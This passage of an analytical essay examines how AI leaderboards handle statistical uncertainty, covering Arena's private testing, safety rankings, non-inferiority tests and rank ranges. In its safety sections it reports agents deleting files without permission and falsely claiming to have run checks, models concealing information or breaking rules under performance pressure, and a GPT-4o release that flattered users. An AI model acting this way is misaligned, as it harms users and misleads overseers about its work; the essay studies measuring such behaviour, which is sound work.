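| 1,000 | 11 | +6 | +17 | +22 |
| 3,000 | 6 | +4 | +10 | +13 |
| 10,000 | 3 | +2 | +5 | +7 |

Singh and colleagues tested this on Arena by submitting the same small Cohere model under two names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The 17-point gap is ordinary chance variation, since each score was uncertain by about 20 points and two identical models with that much uncertainty would differ by about 12 points on average. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap just large enough to be statistically significant at the 95% level.

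When versions really differ, choosing the best one isn't all luck. If true scores vary with a standard deviation of τ and the error of each score has a standard deviation of σ, the share of the apparent gain that is real is

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With 3,000 votes per version and true scores that vary by 15 points, the best of 10 versions would look about 25 points better than the average one, and 21 of those points would reflect real differences in quality. Singh and colleagues' simulation also uses versions of varying quality, so bias explains only part of its gains. The size of those gains is unclear, because the paper's summary gives about 100 points for 10 versions and its main text gives about 50 points for 20.

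A partial order doesn't remove this bias, but it does make the bias less likely to produce a false ranking. Suppose a developer publishes the best of several equal versions, and a rival publishes one equally good model with the same number of votes. The selected version will rank above the rival this often:

| Kind of leaderboard | One version | Best of 10 | Best of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered list | 50% | 91% | 96% |
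| Partial order, 95% test of this pair | 2.5% | 14% | 24% |
| Partial order, corrected for 1,225 pairs | 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.05% |

Selecting the best-scoring version of a model multiplies the error rate in both partial orders. With 27 versions, the 95% test's error rate is nearly ten times the rate it guarantees. The stricter test still produces few false rankings, because inflating a score by 2 standard errors is seldom enough to pass its higher threshold.

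### Arena's reply and what has changed

Arena replied that any developer could submit models, and that it wasn't treating a developer unfairly if another chose to test more. It also rejected the proposal to publish the scores of all private versions, saying that the public couldn't try unreleased models. The programmer Simon Willison notes that voters like the private tests because they get to try new models first.

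Equal access would make the competition fairer, but the scores would still be inaccurate. If every developer published the best of 27 versions, all the scores would be too high, especially for new models with few votes.

If a developer selects a version based on 3,000 private votes and Arena pools these with 9,000 cast after the release, an initial inflation of 13 points falls to about 3. But a new model gets most of its attention in its first days on the list, before new votes have corrected much of the inflation. An operator could avoid this by calculating the public score only from votes cast after the developer has chosen which version to release.

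Singh and colleagues also proposed limiting the number of private versions, for example to three at a time, and sampling models more evenly. They found that a single model from Google or OpenAI could appear in up to 34% of a day's battles, while models from Reka, a small company, never appeared in more than 3.3%. Arena has since given rare matchups more weight and reserved a share of battles for public models, but private testing continues.

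### Tuning a model for votes

Developers can also train a model to win votes. Singh and colleagues trained several versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied how much of it came from Arena. Raising this share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, the automated test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other tasks. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, so the companies with the most battles also had the most data to train this way.

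The best-known case is Llama 4 Maverick. Meta released it in April 2025 and advertised an Arena score of 1,417, which was second place. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not to the model people could download. Arena changed its policies and said Meta should have made this clearer. The released version later entered the leaderboard in 32nd place. Singh and colleagues point out that nothing had guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the publicly available one.

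A partial order wouldn't have prevented this, because voters did prefer the experimental version, by a margin far too large to be luck. The problem was that buyers couldn't get that version. Only a rule that the listed model must be the released one would have helped.

Partial orders could still weaken the incentive to chase small gains. On a numbered list, one extra point can put a model first. In November 2024, the lead passed from an experimental Gemini model to a new version of ChatGPT-4o and back to another Gemini within a week. Singh and colleagues suspect this happened because both companies were testing many versions at once. If first place required a reliable lead, a few points gained through luck or polish would rarely be enough.

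But a partial order would give developers a reason to keep their models' vote counts low. A model with few votes has a wide interval, so few models will rank reliably above it, and if none do, its developer could advertise that no model is better. Releasing a new version every few weeks would keep the interval wide. An operator could prevent this by listing models separately until their intervals are narrow enough.

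### Who acts on the ranking

How much harm forced rankings do depends on whether people act on them. Avelar Menendez and colleagues write that acting on noisy rankings can lead to misallocation and welfare loss, but their evidence is about the rankings, not the decisions people base on them.

Arena has used rankings directly in its policy for retiring models. The policy, quoted by Singh and colleagues, allowed it to retire a model after 3,000 votes if more than three providers offered "strictly better" models by overall Arena score at the same price or less. At that point, a score is still uncertain by about 12 points. Suppose a model has seven rivals from different providers, all exactly as good and no more expensive. Luck alone would put at least four of them ahead half the time, and Arena could then retire the model. Under a partial order, Arena could retire it only if at least four rivals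 were reliably better. The policy explains only some removals. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that had almost stopped receiving battles, while Arena had officially listed 47 as retired.

Journalists also pay attention to first place. In a report on the Epoch index, the news site ProPakistani noted that Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by only one point but called the result significant because it put Anthropic first. One point is well within the index's usual uncertainty. In a November 2026 headline about its benchmark of 206 professional tasks, the research company SemiAnalysis wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra "takes the crown" but is bad at software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) added in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the price of Fable 5.2 wasn't justified for many tasks.

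Developers who pay for models seem to consider more than rank. The Stochastic Parrot's *Smartest isn't most used* (2026), an automated analysis, compared 26 models' scores on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis with 30 days of their traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. It found no detectable relationship. The highest-scoring model was fifth in usage, and the most-used model scored below the median.

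This is weak evidence that rankings don't matter. The analysis includes only models that were already among the 50 most used on at least one day, so any model that failed because of a low score is missing. Its margin of error is also wide enough that the top-scoring model could be getting five times as much traffic as the lowest-scoring one because of its score, and the effect could be far larger once price is taken into account. The analysis also used an index of benchmarks, not Arena's ranks.

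Evidence on company purchasing and public procurement is scarcer still. There seems to be no published study of how often buyers choose a model because of its rank, or of what they lose by doing so. Usage and scores alone can't show whether rank influences choice, because good models may attract both users and votes. Arena's changes of method would make a better test. When Arena reweighted its votes in July 2025, a model's rank could change overnight while the model stayed the same. If its traffic shifted over the next few days relative to models whose ranks didn't move, that would suggest users were following the leaderboard.

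## Rankings in safety-relevant deployment choices

Safety affects at least three decisions about models. A developer decides whether a model is safe enough to release. A clinic or bank decides which released model to use in a sensitive role. Developers also decide what to train their next models to do.

### Whether a model is safe enough to release

Deciding whether to release a model requires an absolute standard, which no ranking supplies. Suppose three models cause harm in 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% of uses. If the rates were 10%, 20% and 30% instead, the ranking would be the same, but a developer who would have released all three models might release none. A partial order doesn't help, because it also contains only comparisons.

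People sometimes treat a model's rank as a judgment of whether it is safe. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score on a risk index, "making it the current safest frontier model". That may have been true, but being the safest or most dangerous of several models doesn't determine whether a model is safe enough for a particular use.

Suppose, for example, that a laboratory switches off three models' safeguards and tests whether they can hack into a simulated company network without human help. Two succeed in every run, and the third never does.

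A leaderboard of these results would show two models tied for first and the third below them. A risk rating depends on what a model can do, regardless of how other models perform. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy requires safeguards for any model that reaches "Critical", the highest level, even during development. Whether such a model is safe to release then depends on how well its safeguards work, which a test with the safeguards off can't show.

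One reason to compare models at this stage is that releasing a model may add little risk if an equally capable one is already public, because attackers could use the existing one. But this argument requires evidence that the existing model is as capable, and the lack of a clear difference in votes isn't such evidence. The argument also lets standards slip if each developer uses the last release to justify its own.

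### Why "unresolved" doesn't mean "equally safe"

Suppose a clinic uses model A to answer patients' questions and is considering model B, which is cheaper. It gives each model 1,000 test questions, and reviewers find harmful advice in 4 of A's answers and 9 of B's. If the trials are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.004 × 0.996 / 1,000 + 0.009 × 0.991 / 1,000) = 0.36 percentage points

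B's rate is 0.5 points higher, with a 95% interval from 0.2 points lower to 1.2 points higher. Because the interval includes zero, a partial-order leaderboard would leave the pair unranked. Methods designed for rare events give a slightly wider interval.

If the clinic took this to mean that the models are equally safe, it would switch to B and save money. But at 100,000 questions a month, B would give an estimated 500 more harmful answers a month than A, and the true figure could be as high as 1,200.

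Medical researchers have a standard tool for this situation, the non-inferiority test. They use it when a new drug is cheaper or easier to take than the existing one, and they need to know that it isn't much worse. For the clinic, the test has three steps:

1. Before seeing any results, decide how much extra harm would be tolerable. This is the tolerated margin.
2. Calculate the interval for B's extra harm.
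3. Accept B only if the whole interval lies below the tolerated margin.

B fails if the tolerated margin is 5 extra harmful answers per 1,000, because the interval extends to 12. It passes if the margin is 15, even though it gave more than twice as many harmful answers as A. The choice therefore depends on the kind of harm. Five extra errors per 1,000 might be tolerable for questions about opening hours, but not for questions about drug doses.

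A non-inferiority test can disagree with an ordinary test in either direction. With a tolerated margin of 5:

| Interval for B's extra harmful answers per 1,000 | Ordinary test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to 12 | unresolved | B fails |
| −3 to 3 | unresolved | B passes |
| 1 to 4 | B is worse | B passes |
| 6 to 12 | B is worse | B fails |

A partial order leaves the pairs in the top two rows unranked, but only one of the two gives the clinic reason to think switching is safe.

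If A and B were both new to the clinic and cost the same, the clinic should pick A. With no other information, A has about a 92% chance of being the safer model, and the regret argument applies to harm as well as to quality.

The clinic may also have an absolute limit on the rate of harmful answers. Considered separately, A's 4 harmful answers are compatible with true rates from about 0.1% to 1.0%, and B's 9 with rates from about 0.4% to 1.7%. If the limit is 1.5%, the clinic can be confident that A meets it but not that B does. Two models can therefore be unranked even though only one has been shown to meet the limit.

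### How a weak test makes every model look tied

Suppose the clinic had asked each model only 50 questions. If the true rates are 0.4% for A and 0.9% for B, A has an 82% chance of a perfect record and B has a 64% chance. Both would be perfect about half the time. On a safety leaderboard built on tests this small, most models would tie for first place.

A perfect record means little after so few trials. If a model causes no harm in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n:

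| Trials without harm | Highest rate still plausible at 95% |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |

If a tie counts as proof of equal safety, a developer who wants its model to look as safe as a rival's has a reason to run few trials. A non-inferiority test reverses this incentive, because a small test gives a wide confidence interval and the model fails. If A and B both have a harm rate of 4 per 1,000, the test needs about 2,500 trials per model to give B an 80% chance of passing with a tolerated margin of 5 per 1,000, and about 62,000 with a margin of 1 per 1,000.

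A large test can also fail to detect differences in safety. If the clinic asks 10,000 questions about opening hours, neither model will give dangerous medical advice, the interval will be narrow, and B will pass. Drug researchers face the same problem when a badly run trial makes two drugs look alike. One remedy is to include a model known to be unsafe, such as one with its safety training removed. If this model scores about the same as the others, the test can't show that the others are equally safe.

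Whoever proposes the switch to B should usually bear the burden of proof. At the clinic, that is the management, which decides how many trials to run and keeps the savings, while patients suffer the harm. But a rule that favours A makes sense only if A is itself acceptable. If nobody has tested A properly, or if patients would otherwise get no advice, delay can also do harm. The clinic should then hold A to the same absolute limit as B.

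Non-inferiority also isn't transitive. Suppose the clinic replaces its model every year, each time accepting one that gives 4 more harmful answers per 1,000 than the last, within the tolerated margin of 5. After five years, its model gives 20 more harmful answers per 1,000 than the original. An operator therefore can't chain non-inferiority results into a ranking, though it can chain results showing that one model is better than another. Comparing every candidate with the original model, or with a fixed limit, prevents these increases from accumulating.

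### What users can judge about safety

Published safety rankings use several kinds of evidence, and users' votes are probably the weakest. In the HUMAINE study, Petrova and colleagues asked participants which model was better overall and which was better on "Trust, Ethics & Safety". Participants chose a tie in 65% of comparisons on the second question, but in only 10% on the first.

The researchers suggest that the models may have become similarly safe, or that the conversations may not have given participants enough to judge by. The second explanation seems more likely to matter, since participants chose their own topics and mostly looked for information, and a chat about football or a recipe gives a model few chances to do anything dangerous.

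Such conversations could hide even a large difference in safety. If one model gives dangerous advice in 1 conversation in 1,000 and another in 1 in 100, neither will give any in at least 98.9% of comparisons. Participants may also miss dangerous advice when it does appear, because most people don't know enough to recognise a wrong drug dose.

Ties also reduce the amount of evidence, since 2,000 comparisons yield 1,800 decisive votes at a 10% tie rate but only 700 at 65%. Some models' ranks still differed between the questions. Magistral Medium was in the group just behind the top two overall, but came 12th on trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues recommend purpose-built scenarios, such as conversations on sensitive topics or requests for high-stakes advice.

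### Arena's Alignment Index

Arena bases its safety ranking on what models do rather than on users' judgments of them. The Alignment Index, which Arena (2026) introduced on 8 October, compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which users gave AI agents real work. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), it measures unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. An unauthorized action is one the user didn't ask for, such as deleting files. False attribution means crediting a statement or fact to the wrong source, and deceptive completion means claiming to have finished work that the agent hasn't done.

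Arena lists GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that several OpenAI models are near the top of the preliminary list, with Opus 5.5 sixth and a Claude Fable model ninth. Arena found that newer generations do better, but even the leading models sometimes delete files without permission or claim to have run checks they never ran.

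How many of the 27 places such data can settle depends on how common the failures are. If Arena's sessions were spread evenly, each model would have about 3,300. A second model would then have to be this much worse before the data separated the two:

| Better model's failure rate | Its expected failures | Worse model's rate, testing one pair | Worse model's rate, correcting for all 351 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
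| 5% | 167 | 6.1% | 7.2% |
| 1% | 33 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 0.3% | 0.7% |

For common failures, the index could separate good models from bad ones, but seldom models ranked next to each other. If the 27 rates were spread evenly between 5% and 10%, adjacent models would differ by only about 0.2 percentage points. For rare failures, which include many of the worst ones, one model could be several times as dangerous as another without the data showing it.

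The general Agent Arena has a sound design for such comparisons. It draws a model at random for each session, so a cautious model can't score well merely because cautious users choose it. Every estimate comes with a 95% interval, according to its methodology page (Arena, 2026), but readers may not see the intervals. Arena's related *Coding Index* (2026) gives each of its 69 agents a single numbered place and marks some new entries as preliminary. On 22 November it put Claude Sonnet 5.5 third with 1,329 points and Gemini 4 Neon fourth with 1,327.

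The Coding Index doesn't include the alignment measures, and its order looks quite different. Anthropic's models held the top three places, and no OpenAI model was above sixth. The two lists are from different months and cover somewhat different models. Still, a company that cares about both coding and unauthorized actions may well find that neither of its two leading candidates is better on both. A partial order would leave such a pair unranked, even with perfect data, and the company would have to decide how to weigh safety against coding ability.

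The definition of failure also affects the order. On 30 September, Arena changed its measure of how well agents respond to correction. The old measure counted only the turns after a user had corrected a mistake, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. On 12 October, Arena fixed a similar fault in its measure of command-line errors, and many models changed position. In the same way, a per-session count of unauthorized actions will make an agent that attempts less look safer than one that does more work with the same caution.

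Arena's term "deceptive completion" may also cover quite different kinds of behaviour. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American think tank CSIS, separates ordinary errors, such as accidentally giving false information, from cases in which a model conceals information or exploits a loophole to reach a goal. An agent that wrongly reports having run a test might be doing either. Both mislead the user, but the second should worry a developer much more.

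### Several kinds of harm in one score

*ODCV-Bench*, a smaller leaderboard, tests whether agents break ethical, legal or safety rules when they are under pressure to meet a performance target. It scores each of its 40 scenarios for severity from 0 to 5, and reports both the average severity and the share of scenarios that score 3 or more. These two measures can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose one agent scores 5 in four scenarios and another scores 3 in six, and both score 0 in the rest. The first misbehaves less often (10% against 15%), but its average severity is higher (0.50 against 0.45).

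With only 40 scenarios, the uncertainty is also large. If the scenarios are a random sample of the situations an agent will meet, an observed misbehavior rate of 30% has a 95% confidence interval of about 14 percentage points either way.

A much broader test, *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), ran 24 models through 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours in six categories, from honesty to scheming. An AI judge scored the answers. A factor analysis found that models that did well on some behaviours tended to do well on others, which is some justification for a single safety score. But a model with a high average can still fail badly on one behaviour, so the public table for a test of the same 37 behaviours, *Behavioural AI Safety Evaluations*, lists each model's "weak spot" next to its rank and score.

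A model's weakest behaviour is harder to measure than its average. With 904 scenarios, an 80% pass rate is uncertain by about 2.6 points either way. Each of the 37 behaviours has only about 24 scenarios, so the uncertainty for a single behaviour rises to about 16 points. The lowest of the 37 scores will often be low partly by chance. An operator who ranks models separately on every behaviour would need far more scenarios to tell many pairs of models apart.

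EuroSafeAI, a project hosted at the University of Toronto, averages several scores derived from sources such as the EU's AI Act. The table in EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* includes these rows:

| Model | Overall | Component scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 59, 100, 68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75 | 60, 100, 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73 | 51, 96, 71 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 | 49, 93, 68 |

GPT-5.5 has the highest average here, but GPT-5.4 scores higher on one component and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on another. Under Pareto dominance, these three models are unranked against each other. GPT-5.5 and Gemini rank above DeepSeek V4 Pro, but GPT-5.4 does not, because it has 64 on a component where DeepSeek has 68. Someone whose main concern is the third component should prefer Gemini, even though it has the lowest average of the three.

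EuroSafeAI also assigns letter grades, and every model from 2nd to 16th place has a B. This avoids exaggerating small gaps within the group, but it hides larger ones, since a B covers scores from 65 to 79. One of these models has exactly 65, so it would get a lower grade if it scored one point less.

Many of these rankings depend on AI judges, whose mistakes matter most when harm is rare. Suppose a judge catches every harmful answer but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Two models with true harm rates of 0.4% and 0.9% would appear to have rates of 1.4% and 1.9%. Most flagged answers would be harmless, and the second model would look only about a third worse than the first, even though it gives harmful answers more than twice as often. Running more trials would not correct this error. Judges may also favour some models. Arena found in September 2026 that AI judges chose their own answers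 70% more often than people chose those answers.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* handles doubtful cases more carefully. Its AI judge marks whether each session contains misbehaviour, whether that decision was a "tough call" and whether the misbehaviour was severe, meaning flagrant or seriously damaging. An operator could use such labels to rank agents on severe cases alone, then reverse the tough calls and check whether the order changes. The operator should leave any pair unranked if its order changes.

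### What developers train towards

Rankings can affect safety indirectly if developers train models to win votes, because people sometimes vote for behaviour that harms them. Training on users' approval went wrong in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The model flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

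In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had changed the rewards a model receives for good answers during training, adding one based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear).

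The warning signs before the release were weak. The model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small share of users tried it and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the model.

The ratings came from ChatGPT's own users and went directly into training, without any ranking in between, so the format of a leaderboard did not cause this. A partial order would not have prevented it either. If users prefer flattering answers, more votes only make the flattering model's lead more certain, and a partial order would put it on top.

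Later research suggests that users often prefer sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict in their own lives with a model. Participants who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more, were more willing to use it again and rated its answers as better, so an arena that ranks models by user votes would have recorded a win for the more harmful answer.

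Developers also tune models for arena votes, as the Llama 4 case showed. Arena responded to that dispute by releasing more than 2,000 battle results for public review, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Arena now trains models on votes itself, and reported in October 2026 that training on 5 million votes had lifted the image model FLUX.2-dev to second place on its live leaderboard.

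That training combined the votes with rewards for meeting explicit criteria. The same approach could help with chatbots if the criteria penalise flattery, though this requires defining flattery and measuring it reliably. An operator could also estimate flattery's effect on votes and remove it from the scores, as Arena does with length and formatting. OpenAI's own remedy was closer to a threshold, a promise to block future releases over problems like sycophancy even when users in trials preferred the new model.

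## What happens when rankings are published as ranges

A partial order can improve people's choices only if they use it as a partial order, and they might instead turn it back into a numbered list. Arena has displayed uncertain ranks in two ways, and publishers of school league tables and university rankings have faced the same problem for longer.

### Arena's tied ranks and unique ranks

Arena used to give tied ranks. A model's rank was one more than the number of models whose score intervals lay entirely above its own. In Cherry Studio's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), a copy of the list from 25 June 2025, these were the top six entries:

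| Developer | Score | Interval | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,477 | 1,472–1,482 | 1 |
| Google | 1,446 | 1,440–1,450 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 1,428 | 1,425–1,433 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 1,428 | 1,424–1,433 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 1,418–1,429 | 3 |
| xAI | 1,422 | 1,417–1,426 | 3 |

A rank of this kind is a best case. LMSYS designed it in a 2024 paper so that, with a chosen probability, no model would be placed below its true rank. The rule didn't similarly limit the chance of placing a model too high, so it favoured models with few votes and wide intervals.

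Arena has since replaced the tied ranks with a unique rank for each model and a rank spread beside it. Arena's announcement is undated, but the copy above shows that the change came after June 2025. Arena said it made the change because the new ranks are easier to interpret and reflect uncertainty more accurately. It describes the unique ranks as its current best estimate of the true order.

If the six models at the top of the November 2026 list were the only ones on the board, the two displays would look like this:

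| Model | Old rank | Current rank | Current rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Muse Wonder | 1 | 3 | 1–6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 4 | 3–6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 5 | 3–6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6 | 3–6 |

The old display puts Muse Wonder in joint first place, above three Claude models that its interval overlaps. The old rank column doesn't show that Muse Wonder could also be last. The current display does, but its most prominent column now contains an order that the votes only partly support. Neither display shows which pairs of models can be ranked from the votes.

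### League tables for schools and hospitals

In 1996, the statisticians Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter examined league tables of schools and hospitals. Exam results partly reflect which pupils a school admits, so a fair comparison has to adjust for how well the pupils were doing when they arrived. After Goldstein and Spiegelhalter adjusted for this and added intervals, they couldn't separate most schools from one another. The ranks of hospitals and surgeons were also very uncertain. They warned that reading too much into such ranks was unfair to the institutions and could waste effort on differences that weren't real.

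A year earlier, Goldstein and Michael Healy had proposed a way to draw the intervals. Readers tend to check whether two bars overlap, which is too strict a test for a single pair if the bars are ordinary 95% intervals. Goldstein and Healy therefore shortened the bars to 1.39 standard errors in each direction. If two scores have equal and independent errors, their bars then stop overlapping exactly when the gap passes a 95% test:

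2 × 1.39 × standard error ≈ 1.96 × √2 × standard error

On an arena leaderboard, a score with a 95% interval of ±5 points would get a bar of about ±3.5, and two such bars would stop overlapping when the scores differ by 7.1 points. Correcting for all 1,225 pairs among 50 models would lengthen the bars to about ±7.4.

No single bar length is right for every pair when some scores are much less certain than others. Carbon's ±10 and Claude Opus 4.6's ±3 would shrink to about ±7.1 and ±2.1, so their bars would stop overlapping at a gap of 9.2 points, although a 95% test requires 10.4. The shortened bars are still more accurate than ordinary intervals for comparing two models by eye.

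### Ranges for 5,000 doctoral programmes

The largest experiment with published rank ranges was an assessment of American doctoral programmes. The National Research Council's *A Data-Based Assessment of Research-Doctorate Programs in the United States*, released in September 2010, covered more than 5,000 programmes in 62 fields at 212 universities. It gave each programme two ranges of ranks, whereas the council's previous assessment, from 1995, had given ordinary ranks.

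The council collected 20 measures of each programme, such as publications per faculty member and the time students took to finish, and combined them using two sets of weights. For the "S" ranking, it asked academics which measures mattered. For the "R" ranking, it asked academics to rate a sample of programmes and worked out which weights would best reproduce their ratings. The two methods gave different weights to size, for example, because academics tended to rate large programmes higher even though few said that large programmes were better.

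The council calculated the ranges by drawing half of the academics' responses at random, calculating weights, ranking the programmes, and repeating this 500 times, according to Times Higher Education's *Revamped US research PhD rankings cause bewilderment* (2010). The calculation also allowed for year-to-year changes in the data. The published range left out the highest and lowest 5% of ranks.

Some of the ranges were informative. The University of Michigan's mathematics programme was between 4th and 12th on the R ranking and between 7th and 20th on the S ranking. But in communications, Michigan's R range was 2 to 58, and the University of Texas at Austin's was 1 to 69. Michigan's graduate dean, Janet Weiss, asked in Inside Higher Ed why some fields had such enormous ranges. The ranges combined disagreement about what makes a good programme with noise in the measurements, so readers couldn't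 tell from a range which had made it wide. An AI leaderboard has the same problem if it marks a pair as unranked without showing whether there are too few votes or users disagree.

The committee's chair, the astronomer Jeremiah Ostriker, called the approach "a little bit unsatisfactory, but at least it's honest". When a reporter asked whether anyone on the committee would defend the rankings, nobody did. The council described the rankings as illustrations and declined to endorse them.

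*The NRC Rankings of Political Science Departments* (2010), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, welcomed the uncertainty because people make too much of specific ranks and many departments are very similar. Debra Stewart, president of the Council of Graduate Schools, called the ranges "perplexing in a very healthy way" in Marris's *U.S. graduate school ranking names no winners*. But a graduate dean quoted in Cunnane's *Mixed reviews greet delayed US research rankings* (2010) objected that "the results are not rankings".

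Much of the criticism had little to do with ranges. The data were about five years old, and Weiss estimated that a quarter of Michigan's arts and science faculty had changed since then. The University of Washington said the council had used incorrect faculty lists for its computer science programme. Communications of the ACM's *Doctoral Program Rankings For U.S. Computing Programs* complained that the council had long ignored conference papers, the main way computer scientists publish. A numbered list built from the same data would have deserved the same complaints, so the poor reception is weak evidence against publishing ranges.

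### How the ranges became lists again

There is better evidence about how people used the ranges. Universities quoted the favourable end. The University of Oregon announced that its biology programme ranked "as high as 17th" of 120. The University of Minnesota's *Ph.D. programs fare well in National Research Council Assessment* (2010) reported that nearly half of its science and engineering programmes ranked as high as the top 10%. Dartmouth (2010) celebrated a top-10 place in pharmacology but told readers that this was the upper boundary of a range. Princeton's officials counted 21 of its 35 programmes as "at or very near the top", although the Princeton Alumni Weekly noted that the findings made it hard to say who was best in any field.

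"As high as" is an easy standard to meet. If 20 programmes were equally good and equally likely to get any rank, each would have a range of about 1 to 19, and all 20 could truthfully advertise a rank as high as first.

Inside Higher Ed made a table of every department that could rank as high as first, second or third, for readers who wanted to know which departments ranked highest. A table hosted by Michigan State University sorted the National Research Council's programmes by the best end of their R ranges and renumbered them, so that plant sciences programmes were numbered from 1 to 115.

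Sorting programmes by the best rank in their range favours those with more uncertain ranks. Texas's communications programme, whose range was 1 to 69, would share first place, above any programme with a range of 2 to 4. Arena used the same rule for its tied ranks. If a publisher provides only ranges, other people may turn them into a single list, which may well be worse than the publisher's own would have been. That is a good reason for Arena to keep publishing its best estimate of the order.

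Institutions also used the results to decide which programmes to close, according to Communications of the ACM, even though the rankings were published as ranges. The article doesn't give enough detail to show whether those decisions depended on ranks that the data couldn't support.

### What readers do with ranks and intervals

College applicants reacted to the form of a ranking quite differently than universities did. In *Salience in Quality Disclosure*, Luca and Smith (2013) studied the college rankings in the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*, which sometimes ranked colleges explicitly and sometimes listed them alphabetically. When the magazine printed the ranks, moving up one place increased a college's applications by about one percentage point. When it listed colleges alphabetically, Luca and Smith found that rank had no effect, even though readers had data on the colleges' quality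 and an explanation of how to calculate the ranking.

Applicants could have worked out the order from these data, but apparently they didn't. An AI leaderboard that listed its leading models alphabetically might therefore stop readers from acting on tiny gaps, but it might also lead them to ignore large ones. Choosing a college is very different from choosing a language model, which a company can test in an afternoon. Developers, like the universities in 2010, have a strong reason to work out a rank and advertise it.

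Intervals are hard to read even for people who use them at work. In a 2005 experiment, Sarah Belia and colleagues showed 473 published researchers two averages with error bars and asked them to adjust the figure until the difference was just statistically significant. Many badly misjudged how the bars relate to significance. Communications of the ACM, in its criticism of the doctoral rankings, wrote that a programme's rank had a 95% probability of lying within the published range, but the council's ranges were 90% intervals.

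None of these studies tested a partial order of AI models. A leaderboard operator could test one by showing each visitor one of several displays at random, such as a numbered list, a list with rank spreads or an unordered group of leading models, and then asking them to choose between models at stated prices. The operator could check how often people pay extra for a lead that the votes haven't established, and how often they overlook an established lead.

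### Marking the settled pairs on a list

The obvious objection to publishing a partial order is that its diagram would be unreadable. Suppose 100 models are spaced 3 points apart, and one ranks above another if it leads by more than 15 points. This ranks 4,465 of the 4,950 pairs, or 90%. But each model in the middle has lines to six models below it, and the whole Hasse diagram has 549 lines, most of them crossing others, compared with 99 lines for a total order.

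Instead of publishing the diagram, the operator can keep the familiar list, sorted by score, and let a reader select a model. The page would then shade the models reliably above it in one colour and those reliably below it in another, and leave the rest white. Selecting the 50th model in this example would leave five white rows on each side. On Arena's list, selecting Carbon would show that it is reliably above the three Claude models, which readers can't tell from the rank spreads.

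Readers who ignore the colours in this display still get the best estimate of the order, but they miss which differences are reliable. The shading also shows results for only one model at a time, and it is lost when a journalist copies the top ten into an article. A printed version could include a column with the number of models reliably above and reliably below each model, but this wouldn't identify them.

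### A top set, and who can claim to be in it

An operator could also publish a top set, containing every model that no other model reliably beats. If there is a 95% probability that all the rankings in a partial order are correct, there is at least a 95% probability that the best model is in this set. The set is useful for someone who wants a shortlist to test, but it doesn't rank the models within it or help a buyer who can afford only cheaper, lower-ranked models.

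Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, propose a related display. They studied SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI systems on 500 software tasks. Two of the 173 entries shared the lead with 79.2%. The researchers drew 268 tasks at random, with replacement, ranked all the entries on those tasks, and did this 5,000 times. The joint leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of these trials, and the third-placed entry in 26.4%.

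They then used the trials to calculate a rank interval for each entry and grouped the entries into tiers. Starting from the top of the list, they added entries to a tier as long as the intervals of all the entries in it shared at least one rank. The top tier contained 13 entries. Several models shared the top tier on 12 of the 14 benchmarks they examined.

Tiers are compact, but this tier rule, like Arena's overlap rule, can hide settled results. It would put Arena's six leading models in one tier, whereas the top set would contain only the two Gemini models and Muse Wonder.

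Developers would advertise a place in a top set or tier, as they already have with tied ranks. In January 2025, Willison noted that Mistral's Codestral 25.01 had a "joint first place" with two other models on Copilot Arena, a leaderboard for coding assistants. If 13 developers can claim to be joint first, the claim helps each of them less, but buyers may not know how many others share it. The operator could print the size of the set next to every badge, for example "one of 13 models not reliably beaten".

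A more serious objection is that a top set rewards small or noisy evaluations. Suppose the leader has 1,520 ± 3 points and two challengers have the same score:

| Challenger | Score | Points behind the leader | Reliably behind? | Shown to be within 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1,515 ± 4 | 5 ± 5 | no | yes |
| Y | 1,515 ± 20 | 5 ± 20 | no | no |

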